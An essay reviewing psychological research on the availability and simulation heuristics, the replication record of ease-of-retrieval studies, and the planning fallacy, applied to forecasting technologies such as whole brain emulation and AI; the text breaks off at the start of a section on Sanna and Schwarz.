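# The availability heuristic in technology forecasting: how ease of imagining distorts judgements of what will come and when

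## How people judge what is likely by how easily they imagine it

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples or scenarios come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed it in *Availability* (1973) to explain certain systematic errors in judgements of frequency and probability. It matters for technology forecasting because forecasters often have no past examples of an invention to consult. They can instead imagine how it might come about, and how easily they do so may influence their estimates of how likely it is or how soon it will arrive.

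In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI), made this inference openly when comparing AI research with whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The commenter preferred emulation and explained, "I can much more easily imagine the steps necessary to achieve it." This is a preference, not a probability, but the commenter also worried that society is unprepared for emulation, which suggests that they expected it to happen.

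The commenter also observed that AI research had moved gradually, through many separate problems whose solutions did not carry over to one another. Someone replied that with emulation people could at least recognise when they were making progress. These reasons differ from the ease of picturing the steps, since a field's slow record is evidence about the field itself. How easily someone pictures the steps is first a fact about that person, and whether it is also evidence about brains and computers depends on where the ease comes from.

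### Recalling and constructing

Tversky and Kahneman define availability as the ease with which instances or associations could come to mind, so people can judge it without producing the whole list. One can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it, and people can apparently do the same with their own memory and imagination. In one study, Tversky and Kahneman showed 42 people sets of nine letters and gave them seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from each set in two minutes. For other sets, the same people had to write the words down. Across the sixteen sets, the correlation between the average guess and the average number of words written was 0.96. So people judge ease rather well, but they can go wrong when they take it as a measure of how likely something is.

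That sense of ease can come from remembering cases or from imagining them. Someone who wonders whether a couple will divorce may recall similar couples and notice how many of them split up, or may make up stories that end in this couple's divorce and notice how easily the stories come. Errors from relying on recall are easy to demonstrate. Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of 39 names, 19 of them belonging to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who had to say which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names, because those names were easier to remember.

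Forecasters often have to imagine events that have no precedent to recall, such as a laboratory emulating a human brain. Ease of imagining, also called imaginability in the literature, is how readily a person can construct a scenario in which an event happens. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people tell themselves stories that lead from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable story, they treat the event as impossible or nearly so. If they think of many, or of a single compelling one, they consider the event probable. A compelling story may also keep them from thinking of others, especially ones that end differently.

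That passage is very nearly a theory of how technology forecasts go wrong, but in 1973 there was no direct evidence for it. It comes from the closing section of the paper, where Tversky and Kahneman said they were speculating. Their ten studies all concerned countable things, such as words, names and paths through a diagram, because those were the only cases where they had a right answer to compare the guesses with.

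### Ten people and their committees

Of those studies, the committee problem comes closest to the forecaster's position, since nobody has a store of remembered committees to search. Take ten people. How many different committees of two can they form? Any of the ten can be the first member and any of the remaining nine the second, which makes 90 ordered pairs. Each committee turns up twice in that count, so there are 45. Now try committees of eight. To choose eight people who serve is to choose two who stay out, and there are 45 ways to choose two. The answer is 45 again. In general, ten people can form

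10! / (r! × (10 − r)!)

committees of r members. The formula gives the same number when r and 10 − r change places, and it reaches its maximum, 252, at r = 5.

Israeli high-school students gave a median estimate of 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight, according to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the 1974 article in which Tversky and Kahneman summarised this work. The estimates kept falling as the committees got larger, while the true numbers rise and then fall.

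The proposed explanation is that people judge the number of possible committees by how easily they can form the first few. Ten people split into five pairs, so five committees of two with no members in common come to mind almost at once. Any two committees of eight share at least six members, because they have sixteen places to fill from ten people. Each new committee therefore looks much like the last, and it is hard to keep track of which ones have already come up. This would lead people to guess high for committees of two and low for committees of eight.

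The 118 students were split into four groups, and no group estimated two committee sizes that add up to ten. For example, the students who estimated committees of two then estimated committees of six, while other students estimated committees of eight. So no individual student contradicted the symmetry, and perhaps some would have noticed it if they had seen both questions. Tversky and Kahneman also didn't measure how easily the students could construct committees, but inferred it from the structure of the problem. The inference is reasonable, and it held up when they asked 178 other people in how many ways a bus could stop at r of ten stations, which is mathematically the same problem, and got much the same declining curve.

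In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) later measured ease of recall separately from judged frequency. In one minute, students could list on average 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 seven-letter words with *n* in the sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has *n* in the sixth place, so the first kind cannot outnumber the second. Tversky and Kahneman then asked one group how many "ing" words they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many words with *n* in the sixth place. The median answers were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with *n* in the sixth place.

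These answers break the conjunction rule, under which two things together can never be more probable than either alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(B). The chance that a laboratory scans a whole human brain by 2050 and gets a working model from the scan cannot exceed the chance that it scans one by 2050, even if the longer story is more coherent.

### Why the shortcut works, and when it stops working

The shortcut is still a reasonable one, because frequent things are usually easier to recall and likely things are usually easier to imagine. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), a version of the 1974 article written for a conference in Rome, compares such shortcuts to the way people judge distance. A hill looks nearer the more sharply one sees it. That is a decent rule, since haze blurs distant things, but on a very clear day it makes the summit look closer than it is. Knowing about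 the effect does not make the hill look further away, but a climber can learn to recognise clear days and allow extra time.

The shortcut fails when something other than frequency makes an event easy to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman mention that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely for a while, though the film is no evidence that it is. They also cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains treated the floods they had recently lived through as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. These residents could not easily imagine a worse flood, so they assumed they were safe from one.

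Ease of imagining seems a particularly poor guide to likelihood when a technology is new. People learn that likely events are easy to imagine by encountering the same kinds of event repeatedly, and they have no such experience with a first-of-its-kind invention. How easily a forecaster imagines one may still reflect how likely it is, but no one has had the chance to test that link.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* moves from committees to real decisions with the example of an adventurous expedition. People judge its risk by imagining difficulties that the expedition is not equipped to meet. If they vividly imagine enough disasters, the expedition will look exceedingly dangerous, though the ease of imagining disasters need not match their likelihood. When dangers are hard to conceive of or simply do not come to mind, the expedition looks safer than it is. Tversky and Kahneman offered this example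 as an illustration and had no data on explorers.

Vividness, meaning how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking a description is, differs from how easy it is to imagine the event happening. A film about a machine uprising can be gripping but leave viewers with no idea how anyone would build the machines, while a dull engineering plan can make its goal easy to imagine. The evidence that vividness affects judgement is also shaky. Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011), in *Who Believes the Hype?*, quote Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review of the psychological literature, which described the effect as "weak, if existent at all". In the 2011 experiments, people forecast a company's earnings growth after reading either colourful or bland news about it. When the news was good, colourful wording raised the forecasts of people who stood to gain from a fall in the company's shares, but made no difference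 to those who stood to gain from a rise. When the news was bad, the pattern reversed. We therefore can't assume that vivid wording is to blame when a poor forecast follows a striking scenario.

### Running the future in the head

By the early 1980s, Kahneman and Tversky thought that psychologists had studied recall at length but rather neglected construction. They began to address this gap in *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), a short technical report published as a book chapter the next year. People use the simulation heuristic when they judge an outcome's likelihood by running a mental model of the situation and noting how easily it produces the outcome. They can let the model run and see where it goes, or fix the end state in advance and look for a path to it. Forecasters do the latter when the question already names the technology.

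Some paths to an outcome are easier to imagine than others, and probability is only part of the reason. Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car at a junction, and asked them to complete his family's thought, "If only…". When the story had him driving home by an unusual route, 33 students put him back on his usual road and only 2 changed the time he left work. When he had left unusually early by his regular route, 16 changed the time and 8 the route. No student mentioned that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner. People mostly imagine what Kahneman and Tversky called "downhill" changes, which remove something surprising from a story, rather than "uphill" changes, which add something unlikely.

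They thought the same preference applies to stories about the future. A good scenario gets from the present to the target through a series of intermediate events, none of which seems very unlikely. Its plausibility seems to depend far more on its weakest link than on the number of links, and adding intermediate stages can make the ending seem more probable. But each extra event the outcome requires can only lower the probability of the whole chain or leave it unchanged, so a plan can be very likely to fail somewhere even when every link looks sound.

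Kahneman and Tversky expected people who judge by scenarios to favour events for which they can find one plausible story, and to underrate events that could come about in many unlikely ways. This closely fits the LessWrong comment. Suppose one outcome depends on a single well-understood plan with a 50% chance of success, and another could come about in any of ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance. No single story makes the second outcome seem likely, but its probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Kahneman and Tversky also expected people to overrate futures that depend on dramatic events and to underrate slow, incremental change.

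These were hypotheses. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that research was lacking, and they based their remark about weakest links on informal observation. Anchoring may also explain at least some of the over-optimism. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red rather than once from a bag that was half red. The probability of drawing seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so they chose the worse bet. People don't need to imagine a scenario to judge these bets, and Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to anchoring, in which people start from the 90% and adjust too little. A forecaster who is too confident about a project with many stages may be making the same mistake, and ease of imagining may play no part in it.

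### From imagined routes to dates

A base rate is how often things of the same kind have happened in the past. If 4 of 20 comparable projects delivered within ten years, the base rate is 20%. People readily ignore base rates once they have a description to think about. Tversky and Kahneman told some people that a man called Dick came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. With no description, people gave the right odds. With a few lines about Dick that had no bearing on his profession, both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at one half. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this error to judging by resemblance to a stereotype, not to availability. But a forecaster with a detailed scenario has at least as much to distract them from the base rate.

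A route is a complete way of reaching a technology, and a step is something that must be achieved for a route to succeed. Whole brain emulation is one route to a machine with human abilities, and writing the software directly is another. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide, divides the emulation route into three steps: scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scans into a model, and having enough hardware to run it.

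A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. Someone who gives emulation a 20% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2060 has a median date of 2060. Someone who thinks it will probably never happen has no median date. A forecaster who raises the chance of emulation by each year also makes the median date earlier, so overestimating how likely it is and expecting it too soon can be the same mistake.

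If ease of imagining distorts technology forecasts, we would expect two kinds of error. Forecasters would overestimate the probability of a route they can easily picture, or expect it too early. They would also underestimate the probability of a technology, or expect it too late, when nobody has pictured the route by which it will arrive. The commenter of 2010, who had a list of steps for emulation and asked for somebody to supply one for AI, was exposed to both errors.

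## Experiments in which imagining an event made it seem likelier

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested the availability heuristic on a future event, which people could imagine but not remember. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or the sitting president, Gerald Ford, winning. Students who had imagined a Carter victory then gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who had imagined a Ford victory did.

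Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic*, a teaching chapter, that the students knew the scenario was hypothetical. They learned nothing about either candidate from it, so they had no good reason to change their forecasts. Some may have guessed what result the experimenter wanted and given it. The comparison also doesn't show whether imagining a Carter victory raised the students' estimates of his chances, imagining a Ford victory lowered them, or both. A shift need not make a forecast less accurate. Carter won, so imagining his victory moved students towards the right answer, even though it was no evidence that he would win.

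In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined the college football team that had won the previous season's championship having either a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, a prestigious game played after the regular season. But what they imagined made no difference to the win-loss record they predicted. This is a reason for caution in applying the findings to technology forecasts, because a forecaster who names a year is supplying a figure, which is more like predicting a record than predicting an invitation. Other researchers have since tested predicted dates directly.

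Carroll was also arguing against a rival account. In earlier studies, people who explained a hypothetical event then thought it likelier, supposedly because they had built causal connections leading up to it. Carroll thought that imagining the event might be enough, so he had some of his students explain the event as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. This supports his view only weakly, because if he divided his 97 students evenly between the two candidates and the two kinds of instruction, each group had about 24 people, too few to detect a modest difference. It is also hard to imagine Carter winning without thinking of some reason why he might.

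Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding to people's own lives in 1982. People they asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. They also had homeowners imagine watching cable television and enjoying its benefits, and these homeowners were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

A subscription costs money, so these homeowners were probably not just trying to please the experimenter. But it is unclear whether the cable study is about probability. Someone who has just imagined a pleasant evening watching television may want cable more, and can choose to subscribe. The arrest experiment is better evidence, because few people want to be arrested and imagining it should not make it more appealing.

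More recent work on the Covid pandemic suggests that the effect can be useful and that it varies between people. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research in which psychologists improved people's perception of the risks by pairing facts about the virus with imagined consequences. In a companion study, imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of transmission only among older adults.

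### When an event is hard to imagine

In all these experiments, people who imagined an event tended to think it likelier, but this does not show that ease of imagining was the cause. Perhaps any event seems likelier after a few minutes' attention, or people invent causes for it, or they want to please the experimenter. Under any of these explanations, imagining an event should make it seem likelier even when it is hard to imagine.

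Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, saw that an event that was hard to imagine would distinguish these explanations from the availability heuristic. If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, then trying and failing to imagine it should make it seem less likely. The researchers chose diseases because symptoms vary so much in how easy they are to imagine. Almost anyone can picture having a headache, but an inflamed liver is much harder to picture.

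Imagining the disease raised its judged likelihood when the symptoms were easy to picture and lowered it when they were hard to picture. Attention, invented causes and politeness would not explain why trying to imagine the disease lowered the estimate. Obscurity would not explain it either, because an obscure illness might seem rare to anyone who reads about it, whether or not they try to imagine it. Of all the experiments on imagining, this one gives the best reason to think that ease itself matters.

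The result also suggests that asking forecasters to think harder about a technology nobody has pictured arriving might not help. If they try and fail to imagine how it could arrive, they may doubt it more than before, even though their failure could reflect the limits of their own knowledge more than the technology's prospects.

Still, when a person struggles to imagine a disease, either the feeling of difficulty or the thin, unconvincing picture that results could lower their estimate of how likely it is. Relying on the picture looks more like ordinary reasoning from whatever one has managed to think of.

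The effect of ease of imagining is even harder to isolate outside the laboratory. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more firmly in an imagined event in their own future when it is easy to imagine. Belief is also correlated with the quality of the mental image, the familiarity of the event, and how well it fits what people know about their own lives. Since likely events are usually easier to imagine, a correlation between ease and belief is not evidence of bias. Testing for bias requires changing how easy an event is to imagine without changing the reasons to believe in it.

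### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tried to do this with recall. They argued that the classic studies had left open whether people judge by how easily things come to mind or by the content of what they recall. In the experiment with the recorded list of names, for example, listeners could recall about 50% more famous names than less famous ones. They may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or just by how many they recalled. The psychologist Shelley Taylor had written in 1982 that the second possibility would make the heuristic rather trivial, since "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind".

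Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 female students at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. The request for 12 was meant to make recall difficult. In pretests, most people could easily produce 8 or 9 examples but found it very difficult to produce more than 10. A student who has just listed 12 assertive acts has more evidence of being assertive than one who has listed 6, so if she rates herself as less assertive, she seems to be responding to how hard the list was to write.

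Schwarz and colleagues ran the experiment three times, with these average ratings (a higher number means more assertive):

| Experiment | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 40 students, scale of 1 to 10 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 2: 158 students, scale of 1 to 9 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 3: 78 students, scale of 1 to 9, music gave no excuse | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
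| 3: same experiment, music gave an excuse | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the first three rows, people who listed 12 assertive acts rated themselves less assertive than people who listed 6, while people who listed 12 unassertive acts rated themselves more assertive than people who listed 6. Schwarz and colleagues checked whether the longer lists ended with weaker examples that diluted the rest. They had two judges rate the last two examples from a sample of participants in the second experiment, and the last two of 12 were, if anything, better than the last two of 6.

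In the third experiment, everyone wrote their examples while listening to meditation music. The experimenters told some students that the music helped people remember assertive behaviour, and told others that it helped with unassertive behaviour. Students who found 6 assertive examples easily could attribute this to the music only if they had been told that it helped with assertive behaviour. When students had such an explanation, the pattern reversed, and 12 examples influenced them more than 6. If this is right, people treat ease as evidence and disregard it when they learn that it has an irrelevant cause. A forecaster who realises that a scenario comes to mind easily because of a film could, in principle, do the same.

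The statistics are less impressive than the design. The first experiment had 9 or 10 people in each group, and its key result missed the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 (p < 0.071). The result was significant in the second experiment, but an attempt to change how much people trusted their feeling of ease had no significant effect. Schwarz and colleagues wrote that the weakness of the first result was of little concern because the pattern recurred, and for thirty years most psychologists seem to have agreed.

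### How well the evidence has held up

Doubts about the effect of vividness came first, in Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review, but there are exceptions to their verdict. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 experiment in which Karyn Riddle varied how often, how recently and how vividly students saw violence on television. Those who had seen the most vivid violent programmes gave significantly higher estimates of crime and of immorality among the police. But frequency also had a strong influence, and a person who has watched many violent programmes has many instances to recall. One such result is not enough to support the general claim that a striking description makes an event seem likely.

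The evidence on felt ease looked far stronger, if only because there was so much of it. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies in which people listed either few or many examples before making a judgement. On average, the number of examples had a medium-sized effect in the direction that Schwarz and colleagues reported. They also found publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and estimated that it had inflated the standard effect by up to a third.

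Weingarten and Hutchinson then estimated how much of the effect was due to the feeling of ease. Many experimenters had asked participants how easy they found the listing task, and those answers accounted for between a third and a half of the gap between the "few" and "many" groups. The rest must have other causes. For instance, people who have to list many examples of their own assertiveness may start thinking of counterexamples, or may become less confident in what they have listed. So even on a favourable reading of the evidence, a judgement that changes along with ease may have changed for some other reason.

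In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. He argued that the correction for publication bias had failed. Small studies are imprecise, so they tend to reach significance only when they happen to show a large effect. The correction plots each result against its imprecision, draws a line through the points, and extends the line to estimate the effect that a perfectly precise study would show. Weingarten and Hutchinson's corrected estimate was a correlation of about 0.19, but Schimmack noticed that seven results from samples of fewer than ten people were pulling the line upwards. Six of them came from one dissertation on 198 children, whose results had entered the analysis in fragments. When he gave larger samples more weight,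 the estimate fell to 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.040 to 0.052.

Schimmack next compiled his own set of 128 published studies, 83% of which reported a significant result. Their results bunched just above the threshold for significance, and from this he estimated that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant. If so, most of the failures were never published.

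This blog post was not peer reviewed, and its author, Schimmack, doubts much of social psychology. He also acknowledges a weakness in the method, which is that small studies might show larger effects for reasons other than bias. We don't have to rely on any correction, because two research teams repeated the assertiveness experiment with far more people.

In *Moderation of Classic Social Psychological Effects by Demographics in the U.S. Adult Population*, Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019) repeated well-known experiments with a representative sample of Americans. According to Replication Index, 11 of the project's 12 experiments replicated. The exception was the assertiveness experiment, which had 1,325 participants (p = 0.25). Two years later, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated that experiment with 661 participants and also found no effect. They had first run three eyewitness studies,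 with between 312 and 350 participants each, in which people who struggled to list reasons for an identification did not become less confident in it. In three of these four studies, people found the longer list harder, as expected, but apparently took no account of the difficulty.

This is evidence against the claim that people judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, at least when they recall their own behaviour. But people know a good deal about how assertive they are, and Schimmack suggests that ease may matter more where they have no settled opinion. He points to three studies, among the few results he considered strong, in which people who recalled a few low-priced items thought a shop was cheaper than people who recalled many did. He offers this explanation as a conjecture and wants large replications before anyone relies on it. Most people have no settled opinion about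 when someone will emulate a brain, so technology forecasts may be more like judgements of shops than judgements of one's own character.

The failed replications do not directly concern imagination. Carroll varied which event people imagined, Sherman and colleagues varied how hard a disease was to picture, and neither asked anyone to write a long list. But Carroll's experiments come from the same period as the early recall research and had samples of fewer than a hundred, so we should treat their results as tentative too. It would be inconsistent to reject the assertiveness findings because of their small samples but base a theory of technology forecasting on a study of 97 undergraduates.

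### A model of belief by simulation

Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining the Future*, take a different approach. They are economists who want to know how people form beliefs about a risk that is new to them, and they have worked out a mathematical version of the simulation heuristic. In their model, a person who wonders how likely an event is may recall a statistic about it. Otherwise the person recalls some past experience, which need not be of the same kind of event, and uses it as material for imagining the new one. The average estimate is

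π̂ = (1 − θ) × π + θ × m

where π̂ is the estimated probability of the event, π is the true probability, which the person may have learned as a statistic, and θ is the chance that the person consults experience and not the statistic. The letter m stands for the estimate that experience alone would produce:

m = Σ r(e) × σ(e)

Here e is one experience in the person's memory, r(e) is the probability that this experience comes to mind, and σ(e) is the probability that the person, having recalled it, manages to imagine the event. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every experience in memory. Finally,

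r(e) = S(e) / Σ S(u)

where S(e) is the similarity between the experience and the event, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bottom line adds up the similarities of all the experiences u in memory. So an experience is likelier to come to mind the more it resembles the event and the less competition it has. Bordalo and colleagues also assume that σ(e) rises with similarity. A death from pneumonia makes it easier to imagine a death from Covid than losing a job does.

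Suppose that 1% of people who catch a disease die of it, and that someone has three memories to draw on. An uncle's death from pneumonia has a similarity of 0.6 to a death from the new disease, a stay in hospital has 0.3, and a lost job has 0.1. These add up to 1, so they are also the probabilities of recall. Suppose that the uncle's death enables this person to imagine a death from the new disease 30% of the time, the hospital stay 10% of the time, and the lost job never. Then

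m = (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.21

If the person consults experience one time in five, θ is 0.2 and the estimate is (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.21) = 0.05, or 5%. That is five times the true figure, though all three memories are accurate.

If the same person had ten more memories like the lost job, each with a similarity of 0.1 and no use for imagining the disease, the similarities would add up to 2. The uncle's death and the hospital stay would then come to mind half as often, so m would drop to 0.105 and the estimate to 2.9%. Experiences unrelated to a disease can therefore make a person less worried about it, an effect Bordalo and colleagues call interference.

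### Red hair and Covid

The model grew out of three surveys in 2020, in which Bordalo and colleagues asked 4,525 Americans how many of every 1,000 people who caught Covid would die. The average answer was 8.6% and the median 3.3%, while scientific estimates at the time were around 0.68%. At the start of the survey, participants had also estimated how many Americans have red hair, a question included mainly as a quality check and to get people used to the format. The third of participants with the highest estimates of red hair put the Covid death rate at 12.2% on average, against 7.0% for the third with the lowest.

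Fear and politics are unlikely to affect people's estimates of how common red hair is. Bordalo and colleagues infer that some people rely more on what they can recall and imagine, and so overestimate any rare thing they are asked about. In the model, these people have a higher θ. If θ were 0.4 in the example above, where the person had three memories, the estimate would be 9% instead of 5%.

Bordalo and colleagues found that people who gave high estimates of how common red hair is mostly reacted more strongly to their other experiences than people who gave low estimates. This was true both of experiences associated with pessimism about Covid and of those associated with optimism, such as poverty or military service. A simple tendency to write down big numbers would not explain this pattern. However, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.06 for the experiences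 measured in all three surveys, and 0.03 for those measured in only two).

Other patterns in the surveys are hard to explain as sensible learning. People hospitalised in the previous year for something other than Covid put the death rate at 11.8%, against 7.9% for everyone else. People who had survived Covid were more pessimistic about others' chances, though survival is if anything a reassuring sign. People aged 18 to 30 put their own risk of death at 8% on average when it was about 0.01%, while people over 69 put theirs at 3.6% when it was about 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues attribute older people's optimism to interference from a lifetime of memories. But age groups also differ in many other ways, and Bordalo and colleagues designed their model after seeing these results.

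In a pre-registered experiment in May 2023, researchers asked randomly chosen groups among 3,000 people whether they had experienced identity theft, financial struggle or the loss of a loved one to illness. They asked those who had to write about it briefly. Everyone then estimated the chance that a severe cyberattack on American infrastructure would significantly affect them within five years. Being assigned to the questions about identity theft raised the estimates by 0.15 standard deviations relative to a group that was not asked to recall anything, and being assigned to those about financial struggle raised them by 0.14. The questions about loss made no significant difference overall. Participants rated how similar each experience was to a cyberattack on a scale of 1 to 7, giving identity theft 5.95, financial struggle 3.22 and loss 1.95. The results roughly fit the researchers' model,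 which implies that recalling experiences more similar to a cyberattack raises the estimates more.

This is better evidence than the Covid surveys because participants were randomly assigned what to recall. However, it does not isolate the effect of ease of imagining. Participants were estimating whether an attack would hurt them personally, and someone who has just recalled a period without money may reasonably conclude that they could not cope if the banks stopped working. Participants also rated similarity after giving their estimates, so someone who had recalled a bereavement and then given a high estimate might have looked for a resemblance to justify it.

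### From diseases and elections to new technologies

The cyberattack experiment comes closest to technology forecasting, because participants had to imagine a nationwide attack more severe than any the United States had suffered. But a cyberattack does not require a new invention. None of these experimenters asked about the arrival of a technology or varied the number of steps that would have to succeed first, so they did not test Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion that adding stages to a scenario can make it seem more plausible.

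The participants were also mostly students or members of the public who had spent a few minutes on the task. A specialist who has thought about brain scanning for twenty years has many more relevant memories, and Weingarten and Hutchinson cite research suggesting that experts are less likely to judge by how easily something comes to mind. But those twenty years may also have made one particular route easy for the specialist to imagine.

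If Bordalo and colleagues are right about how people judge new risks, estimates for a first-of-its-kind invention should come entirely from m, because there is no statistic to recall and θ is effectively 1. Without the true figure, the person in the example above would put the risk at 21%. Forecasters would likewise give a generous probability to a route to a technology that resembles things they have seen, and a probability near zero to one that resembles nothing in memory, whatever its merits. To test this, someone would have to show people equally promising routes that differ in how easy they are to picture, and ask how likely each is to succeed. They would also have to ask when, because the experimenters here asked only who would win, how many would die or whether something would happen within a fixed period.

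## Experiments and surveys on predicted dates

Psychologists have mostly studied predicted dates by asking students when they will finish their own work, and students usually name a date that is too early. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy. People who make it are confident that their own project will go to plan, although they know that most similar projects have run late.

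Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 Canadian students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit. The researchers also asked for two other dates, one assuming the best possible progress and the other assuming the worst.

| | Average number of days | Students who had finished by the date they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if all goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
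| Predicted, best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Predicted, if all goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

Fewer than half the students met even their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between best estimates and actual times. A set of forecasts can therefore put projects in nearly the right order even when most of the predicted dates are too early.

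To test whether the students had only said what they hoped, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 other students to predict when they would finish assignments and chores, and warned some of them that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. The warning made no difference. On average, assignments took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and tasks such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days against a predicted 5.0. The students had been 74% certain of meeting their dates for the assignments, but 37% of them did. *Backward planning*, a later study of the same error, notes that researchers have found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

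### What people think about when they name a date

Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. Of the students' thoughts, 71% were about plans for the work and its likely progress, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about possible problems. This looks very much like the simulation heuristic, with each student imagining a single smooth path to finishing.

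The smooth path may not have caused the early date. Students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past than students who finished late, but so few mentioned it that the comparison is weak. To test causation, Buehler and colleagues changed what people thought about in a study of 123 students who had to complete a computer tutorial within one or two weeks.

Students in a control group predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, so recalling the past made little difference. A third group recalled their past work, calculated when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

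But the individual predictions in the third group were no more accurate than those in the control group. They missed by an average of 1.9 days, against 1.8, though the errors went in both directions instead of mainly one. The students may have changed their predictions because they accepted that their record applied to the new task, or because writing down a scenario of finishing near the deadline made it easier to imagine.

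### Scenarios that people set aside

In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) found that imagining a late finish was not enough to make it seem likely. Students described how they would complete an assignment, as a best case, a worst case or a realistic account. Each student then gave the date they would finish if events went as described and the date they actually expected to finish. Those who described a worst case did not expect to finish later than the others.

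The worst-case accounts contained 5.9 problems on average, compared with 0.5 in the realistic accounts and 0.1 in the best-case ones. Students who wrote a worst case thought they would finish 0.7 days after the deadline if it happened, but they disregarded it when making their actual prediction. They predicted finishing 1.4 days before the deadline, about the same as the other two groups. Across all groups, students predicted they would finish 1.35 days early, but they finished almost exactly on the deadline.

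Newby-Clark and colleagues found that it made no difference whether students wrote the worst case before or after a best case. When students wrote three different scenarios for one assignment, their predictions followed the first. Students generally found their worst cases less plausible than their best cases, so the next experiment varied plausibility separately from optimism. Students wrote a story about finishing their tax returns either four weeks before the deadline or on the last day, and were told to make it either plausible or implausible. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to finish 19.5 days early, compared with 11.9 days for those who wrote an implausible one. With pessimistic stories, plausibility had no significant effect on the prediction.

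Other students then read these tax stories and predicted when the writers would finish. Readers of an optimistic story predicted 21.6 days before the deadline on average, and readers of a pessimistic story predicted 6.4. Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that the writers had ignored bad scenarios because they wanted to finish early, a wish the readers didn't share. The readers took bad scenarios seriously but still predicted poorly. In the cases where the researchers knew the actual finishing date, readers of optimistic stories were more than nine days too early, and readers of pessimistic stories were about seven days too late.

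This limits how far the planning fallacy applies to technology forecasts. An engineer who predicts when she will finish her own project resembles the writers, but most people who forecast an invention are predicting when someone else will finish. Buehler and colleagues found that people who made such predictions about others expected them to take longer than they actually did. An outsider who expects an invention too soon is therefore probably not committing the planning fallacy in its usual form. The results from the tax readers suggest that outsiders instead lean towards whichever scenario they have just read.

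### Twelve ways to do well

The students who wrote worst cases could imagine a delay, since they came up with about six problems each. But Newby-Clark and colleagues did not ask how hard the problems were to think of. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked about difficulty and also varied it. They had participants list either a few or many reasons for expecting success or failure, a method taken from Schwarz's earlier assertiveness experiment.

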